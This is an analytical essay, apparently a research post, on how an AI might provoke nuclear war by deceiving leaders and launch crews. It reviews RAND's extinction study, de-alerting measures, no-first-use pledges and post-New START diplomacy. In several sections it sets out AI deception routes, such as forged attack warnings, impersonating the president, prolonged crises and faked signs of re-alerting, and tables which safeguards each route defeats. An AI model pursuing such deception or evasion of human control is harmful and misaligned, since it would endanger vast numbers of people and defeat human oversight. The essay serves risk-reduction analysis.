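After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. One reason is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards. For example, an extra guard might be an insider who lets thieves in. Sagan also described "social shirking", when people take less care because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss, and "overcompensation",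 when people take more risks because they feel safer.

Common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation could all happen in a launch procedure. Software that combined satellite and radar data could be a source of common-mode error. Shirking is a danger when launch crews trust their commanders to have checked an order, and the commanders trust the warning officers to have checked the facts. Strategic Air Command came close to overcompensating on purpose in the 1970s, when it moved the unlock code out of the missile bunkers and let officers nap on duty.

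Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's three ideas by simulating a simple security system while adding guards to it. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it can't show how large the effect is in a real nuclear force.

Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied Sagan's argument to Pakistan in response to an article by the journalist Seymour Hersh about secret American help with securing Pakistan's weapons. It described parts of Hersh's article as hard to believe, and raised the concern that Pakistan might create a sort of second arsenal outside its normal depots. A second arsenal would need its own guards and custodians, which would increase the number of people someone could deceive.

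### People who only do their duty

An AI would have to influence fewer people to cause a launch through a misinformed order. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 chance of deceiving the president into ordering a launch, and two other people must then carry out the order. If each does so 90 per cent of the time, the chance of a launch is about 1 in 123. If the AI also had to corrupt those two people, with a 1 in 100 chance for each, the chance would be 1 in a million.

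Someone who checks the president's information therefore reduces the risk more than several people who carry out his order. An adviser with a 50% chance of exposing the deception would halve the risk, which is more than the two dutiful officers achieve together. A second adviser would halve it again only if he had his own evidence.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, which requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. It argues that people can lose control because an AI disrupts this process, even if the AI gains no control itself. A president deceived by an AI has lost control in this sense, because the sensing has failed. Launch codes and the two-person rule protect only the last step, acting on the decision.

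### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is about human extinction, a more extreme outcome than nuclear war. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would try. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by looking at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

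Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explained in Scientific American that the AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. The team concluded that an AI that lacked any of these four things would fail.

The study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer's explanation concerns the effects of the weapons, not the procedures for launching them. He writes that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped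 out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The study therefore concludes that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, but it doesn't rule out an AI starting one.

The study considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could put AI into the decision chain, an AI could deceive the people who decide, or an AI could take control without permission, most plausibly if safeguards had weakened. RAND divided deception into "soft" and "hard" forms. Soft deception uses messages about an enemy that make a strike seem necessary. Hard deception uses manipulated technical data or signals, and would usually require access to a computer system, though not to a weapon.

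The three ways in this list are alternatives, and soft deception requires neither formal decision-making powers nor access to the control systems. The Sociable misreads the passages it quotes and concludes that all three are necessary, so that people would have to give the AI decision-making powers, be deceived by it and also give it access.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It reports that the full study treats deception of key individuals and unauthorised control as serious risks, and stops short of calling them existential only because a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone. The Observatory also objects to using extinction as the test, because an AI might take power without killing most of its opponents. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which had 9 million people in 1940 and surrendered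 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. One reader responded that this changes the question RAND set out to answer. The Rotterdam example shows that force can win control with relatively few deaths, but it does not show that an AI could get anyone to use a nuclear weapon.

An AI that wanted only a nuclear war would need fewer of RAND's four capabilities. It would have to want the war and be able to deceive people. The AI would not have to control the weapons if the president gave the order, or run without human help if it didn't care about surviving.

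### Why a few people may not be enough

Leaders hear from many sources, so if one source is deceived, the others may expose the lie. In October 2022, Russia's nuclear-armed government spread a false "dirty bomb" story. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Putin wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops retreated across the Dnipro river. The American, British and French governments, which had their own intelligence, quickly rejected the story in public. But they also had good reason to distrust the Russian government, and an AI would probably imitate a source that leaders trusted.

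Leaders have also held back when they had a reason to attack. On 27 October 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. In January 1995, Russian officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. He did not launch, though accounts differ on how seriously he took the warning. Rethink Priorities points out that the United States did not launch a nuclear strike even though it could supposedly track Soviet submarines from their bases for much of the Cold War.

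Knight-Boyle writes that the American system has held firm through intense crises and arguably erratic presidents. That record is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much it proves. A Hudson Institute paper cites what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls", in which a false alarm that ends safely may show either that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Also, as far as anyone knows, leaders have had to decide whether to launch during far fewer than ten convincing false alarms. Even if they had faced ten, with a 26 per cent chance of launching each time, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of them launched.

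A president would also have to give the officers around him a believable reason. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he couldn't imagine them answering an illegal order with "You got it, boss", though he admitted it was theoretically possible. As STRATCOM commander, he sometimes made his staff practise scenarios outside their planning guidance, because he thought the attacks of 2001 had shown a failure of imagination. Such practice should help officers facing an invented crisis that nobody had planned for.

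But an AI might not have to invent the whole reason for a launch. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes RAND workshops at which specialists discussed how AI could help one country find another's nuclear weapons. The second country might then consider striking first. An AI could exaggerate a real fear like this, and the leader's other sources would confirm part of the story when asked.

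### The assumptions that decide it

An AI could start a nuclear war by influencing people, without access to the weapons. Whether influencing a few people would be enough depends mostly on how many independent sources of evidence the leader has. If a dozen advisers have all read the same false report, their agreement is little better as evidence than the word of one. Rethink Priorities lists the vulnerability of leaders' sources to disinformation as an open question, and no public study has answered it.

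The number of people an AI would have to influence also depends on whether anyone has time to consult those sources and whether people who doubt a report will tell the president. Knight-Boyle worries that an administration could ignore or dismantle the norms and procedures that protect the launch system. A president who had replaced sceptical advisers with loyal ones would be easier to deceive, even if the locks and codes stayed in place.

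Finally, the "few people" view assumes that a leader who believed the lie would order a launch. Kennedy's restraint suggests that some would not, even after a real attack. The AI might therefore have to convince a leader that waiting would be worse than a nuclear war. That would be very hard if there were no crisis and every sensor was working, but much easier during a war.

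## Taking weapons off alert and promising no first use

A president with a day to decide would be harder to deceive than one with seven minutes. De-alerting would provide that time through physical or procedural changes that make weapons slower to launch. Under a no-first-use policy, a government declares that it will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, which would limit the occasions for a launch. Supporters proposed both measures long before anyone worried about misaligned AI, mainly to prevent accidents and to make rivals less afraid of each other.

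### How long each measure takes to undo

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, and the Princeton scholars Feiveson and von Hippel worked out a detailed de-alerting plan for American and Russian missiles. Their paper, *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), lists the measures and what it would take to reverse them. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, collects the steps that governments had already taken. The table combines the measures from both papers, roughly from the quickest to undo to the slowest.

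| Measure | What it takes to undo | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding not to launch on warning | A change of mind | None |
| Aiming missiles at the open ocean | Loading the real targets again | Seconds to minutes |
| Pinning open the switches that ignite silo missiles | A crew visits every silo and removes the pin | Probably hours |
| Disabling the launchers of truck-mounted missiles | Work on each launcher | At least a few hours |
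| Keeping submarines at sea on "modified alert" | The crew removes flood plates from the launch tubes and makes other preparations | About 18 hours |
| Removing the device that opens a silo lid | A large crane | Longer than for pins |
| Britain's "notice to fire" for its submarine on patrol, since 1998 | Not public | Days |
| Storing warheads apart from missiles | Crews bring back and mount every warhead | Days to weeks |
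| Lower readiness for NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft, since 2002 | Returning aircraft and crews to nuclear duty | Months |

Blair and colleagues did not say how long removing the pins would take. It would probably take hours, but this is a guess based on the 2010 failure at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, when inspecting 50 missile sites took several hours.

A decision not to launch on warning is the easiest measure to adopt. The missiles would stay as they are, but planners would stop preparing to fire them before an attack lands. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, argues that such a policy needs no verification. But Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, points out that the forces would still be able to launch on warning, and that leaders could drop the policy during an alarm that looked serious enough. They would be most likely to do so if the attack looked large,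 and an AI could fake an attack of any size.

Aiming missiles at the ocean, as the United States and Russia agreed to do in 1994, does even less, because crews can reload the targets almost at once. According to Blair and colleagues, a Russian missile launched by accident without a target would automatically switch back to its wartime target.

Pins are a much better safeguard because an AI that had broken into the launch network couldn't pull one out. The Air Force used them on its Minuteman II missiles in 1991. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, another proposal from the 1990s, suggested removing the guidance units from some American missiles and leaving the units in the silos, where crews would have to refit them before a launch.

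Removing the warheads is the strongest measure in the table that applies to long-range missiles, and satellites could detect it, but Russian experts said in the 1990s that their country had too little storage space for the warheads. Submarines pose a different problem, because American crews can reach their missiles from inside the vessel to remove a part, but Russian crews can't.

The shorter physical delays are enough to prevent a launch in response to a false report of incoming missiles, because by the time crews had prepared their own missiles, it would be clear that nothing had landed. A government can also cancel an order to prepare missiles, but it cannot recall missiles it has launched.

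### The race to re-alert

Opponents of de-alerting worry mainly about what would happen in a crisis. Two rivals that had taken their missiles off alert might each rush to make them ready again, and the first to finish could attack while the other was still defenceless.

Suppose countries A and B are in such a crisis. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's result and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

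| | B stays off alert | B re-alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays off alert** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A re-alerts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays off alert, A gets 4 by re-alerting and 3 by waiting. If B re-alerts, A gets 1 by re-alerting and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by re-alerting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both re-alert and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by waiting.

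This argument assumes that the faster side can destroy the other's weapons and escape serious retaliation. Kristensen and McKinzie tested this assumption with two imaginary countries that each had only ten missiles, all in silos and carrying ten warheads each. The attacker aims two warheads at every enemy silo and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile survives, and its warheads could destroy ten cities.

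They also estimated what would happen if the real forces of 2012 were all off alert and one side attacked by surprise. About 88 American or 37 Russian warheads in silos would survive, depending on which side was attacked. If Russia fired its 37 at American cities, there could be more than 115 million casualties, which no sane government would see as a victory.

Suppose this danger reduces the 4 to a 2. A now prefers to wait if it expects B to stay off alert, because 3 is better than 2, but it still prefers to re-alert if it expects B to re-alert, because 1 is better than 0. With these numbers, A should re-alert if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A race can therefore start even if neither side gains from it, and an AI could start one by forging signs that B was secretly preparing.

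Submarines hidden at sea reduce this danger because they let the side that falls behind retaliate even if its silos are destroyed. If A has such submarines, its payoff for waiting while B re-alerts might rise from 0 to 2. A would then do better by waiting whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B waits and 2 instead of 1 if B re-alerts. Forged signs of preparation would no longer give A a reason to race to re-alert.

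This reply works well for the United States, because the plan by Blair and colleagues would have left up to 576 American warheads on six submarines that an enemy couldn't find. It worked less well for Russia, which in 1997 usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea. Its generals feared that they could launch only tens of missiles after an American attack. For a country with few or no submarines on patrol, the original table may still be more accurate.

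Kristensen and McKinzie call the race to put weapons back on alert a "straw man" because it could happen already. In a crisis, the United States would send more submarines to sea and load its bombers, while Russia would disperse its mobile missiles. Each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Kristensen and McKinzie are right that this problem exists without de-alerting, but de-alerting could make it worse, because a country that already has hundreds of missiles ready has less to fear if its rival finishes first. Their stronger argument is that a race lasting three months is much safer than one lasting three hours, since the slower race gives leaders time to talk.

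Another reply is that nobody would need to re-alert land-based missiles in a crisis. They have to be ready within minutes only if the president might want to launch them before an attack lands. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, argues that if a government also gives up that option, there is no race to re-alert. Common Dreams (2015) reported that a group of American and Russian generals took a similar view, because both countries have forces that could survive a first strike. The argument depends on the government keeping to its decision during the crisis, when it would be most tempted to change it.

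### De-alerting in secret

Most plans for taking missiles off alert assume that each side would let the other check that it had done so. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, argues against such checks, summarising his position as "Trust and do not verify". A missile disabled with a pin can't launch by mistake, whether or not a foreign inspector has seen the pin. Verification makes de-alerting harder to agree on. It also causes the race to re-alert, because a country can panic at its rival's re-alerting only if it can see it happening.

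Podvig gives the example of submarines kept too far from their targets to hit them. A government could announce this practice without revealing where the submarines were. Its rival couldn't confirm the claim, but the submarines would still be unable to join a hasty launch.

Forces taken off alert could be vulnerable to a surprise attack. To guard against this, Podvig argues that both countries should regularly and secretly bring their forces back to alert and take them off again. An attacker would then never know when to strike and would have to assume that its target was fully ready.

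Secrecy might also help against an AI that tried to provoke a war. If each side assumed that the other's missiles were ready, it would learn nothing new from a forged report that crews were preparing them. Under a verified agreement, the same report would look like proof of cheating. Inspectors could disprove it, but perhaps not before the side that received it had begun putting its own missiles back on alert.

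However, secret de-alerting does little to make rivals trust each other, and a government could claim to be doing it while changing nothing. Podvig accepts the first drawback. He also admits that methods for hiding the status of silo missiles would need more development and might require non-public knowledge of command systems.

Britain's policy comes close to what he proposes. In 1998 the government refused to keep its submarines in port or store their warheads ashore, because sending a submarine to sea during a crisis could make the crisis worse. But it said the submarine on patrol would normally need days to fire. Outsiders can't see whether the crew has shortened that delay.

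### Why the US government has refused

On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H.W. Bush ordered bombers, 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines to be taken off alert, which took only a few days. A week later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would deactivate more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. No treaty required either step, and the two countries did not race to put weapons back on alert afterwards.

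Officials had raised the same objection beforehand. Kristensen and McKinzie found a 1989 letter in which General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that putting nuclear weapons back on ships in a crisis could send an "exaggerated signal". Two years later he carried out Bush's order to remove the weapons from ships.

The Pentagon formally rejected further de-alerting in April 1999. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that many of the proposed measures were impossible to verify. He considered measures that inspectors could verify, such as removing warheads, more dangerous because reversing them in a crisis "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". Podvig's plan avoids visible measures for the same reason, but doesn't require verification.

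Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert". The promise appeared on the White House website in early 2009 and disappeared after a few months. The Pentagon kept the existing alert levels in its 2010 nuclear review. It feared "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete", according to the review as quoted by NTI.

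That reason is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own May 2012 report to Congress, which Kristensen and McKinzie cite. The report concluded that a Russian attack meant to disarm the United States "will most likely not occur". Such an attack could not prevent American retaliation, mainly because of the submarines at sea. If so, an adversary would have little incentive to attack land-based missiles while crews were re-alerting them. Most of the official studies that might explain the difference are secret.

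Some officials argue that keeping missiles on alert gives the president more time, because missiles that can launch quickly let the president decide later. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, made this argument to Congress in 2012. General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, disagreed, saying that forces kept this ready to launch severely limit a president's deliberation. Payne is right about a president who is determined to launch before an attack lands, but a president who is willing to wait until the attack ends gains nothing from being able to launch quickly.

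Kristensen and McKinzie think there is another reason for refusing, which officials mention less often in this debate. American war plans include destroying an enemy's weapons before it can use them, and missiles that are slow to launch are poorly suited to that. Opponents also argue that weapons that survived a first attack but weren't ready to fire might be lost in a second one. This is a fair concern about missiles in silos, but not about those on submarines.

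### Who promises not to go first

China has promised since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. In 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) make the same promise to each other.

In the doctrine it published in 2003, India promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, but kept the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack. In 2019 Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, said that India had kept to no first use so far and that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

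The United States has considered promising no first use several times and declined. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that the policy would be too risky because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the country and its allies. Allies such as Japan and the NATO members near Russia rely partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion. If they lost confidence in that protection, some might build their own nuclear weapons, which would give an AI more launch procedures to target.

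Other states refuse to promise no first use because they fear losing a conventional war. Pakistan has smaller conventional forces than India and wants India to worry that an invasion could lead to nuclear war. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. Britain and France have made no such promise, and North Korea's 2022 law explicitly allows a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

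### Whether the promise changes the plans

The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Western governments were sceptical, and after German reunification, East German military records supported their doubts, describing Warsaw Pact exercises in which Soviet forces used nuclear weapons early in a war in Europe. Russia's 1993 military doctrine was widely read as abandoning the promise.

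Despite this case, other such promises may be sincere. For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a sudden first strike difficult and was consistent with its pledge of no first use. How a country stores its weapons and what its crews practise are better evidence of its intentions than its diplomats' statements. But even storage is weak evidence, because it may only show that a government feels safe enough to wait.

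China's apparent move towards launch on warning complicates its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese leaders could argue that an enemy has used nuclear weapons once it launches its missiles, so China would still be retaliating if it launched before they landed. But if China launched on a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its promise.

An American promise of no first use would change little by itself. The president's book of strike options might still contain first strikes, crews would have the same training, and an order to break the promise would probably be lawful. The promise would be more serious if the United States also removed those options from the book and stopped exercises that rehearse them. A president who wanted to strike first would then have to ask Strategic Command for a new plan, which would take time and involve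 officers who would want to know why.

Even under the weaker version, an order that conflicted with declared national policy would give the officers who received it a reason to ask questions, as would an order missing the "entering argument" that Kehler would have looked for.

### What each policy would do against an AI

The table compares how both policies would affect the routes an AI might take to cause a nuclear war. De-alerting here means making physical changes to weapons, including those on submarines, which many proposals leave ready to fire.

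| Route | De-alerting | No-first-use |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a missile's controls remotely | Strong protection, since people must undo a physical barrier | None |
| Recruiting or deceiving land-based missile crews | Strong, since maintenance crews would also have to act | None |
| Deceiving a British submarine crew | Some, but the crew can end the delay itself | None if the crew thinks Britain has suffered a nuclear attack |
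| Impersonating the president | Strong, since officers would have time to reach the real one | A little, if the order is for a first strike |
| Faking a missile attack | Strong, since no missiles would land | None |
| Suddenly deceiving the president in peacetime | Good, since officers could check the story | Some |
| Deceiving the president over weeks, or during a war | Weak if the weapons are back on alert | Some, until nuclear weapons have been used |
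| Provoking a war between two states | Some, but visible re-alerting could add to the alarm | Some, if each believes the other's promise |

De-alerting only the land-based missiles would give less protection than de-alerting the submarines too. A president who believed a false report would have less reason to hurry, because the country could no longer launch its most vulnerable missiles before they were destroyed, but he could still order a strike from a submarine.

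A delay gives people time to expose a lie, and how much time they need depends on the lie. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each hour that somebody exposes a false report. The chance of exposure is then about 4 per cent within ten minutes and 98 per cent within 18 hours. If the report is much harder to check, and the hourly chance is only 1 per cent, the chance of exposure is 17 per cent within 18 hours and 97 per cent within two weeks. Storing warheads separately could therefore defeat some deceptions that modified alert on submarines would not.

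As with stored warheads, though, a patient AI could remove the delay in advance by creating a long crisis in which leaders put their missiles back on alert as a precaution.

Even then, re-alerting would give people a warning, because maintenance crews would visit hundreds of silos. Other governments, journalists and legislators might notice and ask what had caused the alarm. A leader who had been deceived in private would then have to explain himself to many more people. A secret measure like the one Podvig wants would lose part of this benefit, since governments would try to hide the crews' work.

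A no-first-use policy is most useful when an AI is trying to get a leader to strike first. Under the policy, a forged intelligence report that a rival was about to attack would not justify a strike, because the attack wouldn't have happened yet. The AI would have to persuade the leader both that the report was true and that he should break a public promise. He might be easier to persuade if his country were losing a real war.

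A no-first-use policy would not stop a leader from responding to a faked nuclear attack, because he would think he was retaliating. India's policy makes an exception for biological and chemical attacks, so faking one of those might be enough there. No-first-use would protect against false warnings only if it required the attack to have already landed, as the Markey-Lieu bill does when read literally. That would also mean giving up launch on warning.

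The policy also wouldn't stop a leader from retaliating against the wrong country after a real nuclear explosion.

### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but not how quickly either side could launch them. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and Donald Trump ignored the offer.

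The end of New START makes verified de-alerting harder, because the plan by Blair and colleagues relied on inspections under an earlier treaty to check many of its measures. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, stopped the data exchanges the treaty required. Satellite images can still show large activities such as removing warheads, but not whether a crew has pinned a switch inside a silo.

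The governments disagree about who should join a new treaty. The United States wants to include China, which the Pentagon expects to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has refused, and Russia says Britain and France should join if China does. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and that he expected them to take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

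Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that they repeated the 1985 US-Soviet statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Neither account mentions any commitment on alert levels or first use.

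Better communication may come sooner than lower alert levels. In February the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021. At Shenzhen, Xi called for open channels and ways to manage crises, and warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. A working channel could help expose a forged provocation if each side believed what the other told it.

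The United States or Russia could also take missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty, as Bush did in 1991. He acted when the Soviet Union was collapsing and its leaders wanted good relations, whereas in 2026 both countries are replacing their missiles and neither has a limit on how many it may deploy. Kristensen and McKinzie proposed starting small, by taking two-thirds of American land-based missiles and one ageing type of Russian missile off alert. They estimated that this would have left each side with at least 660 warheads on alert in 2012. Podvig doubts that partial measures are enough, because a false alarm can still trigger a launch as long as some missiles can launch on warning.
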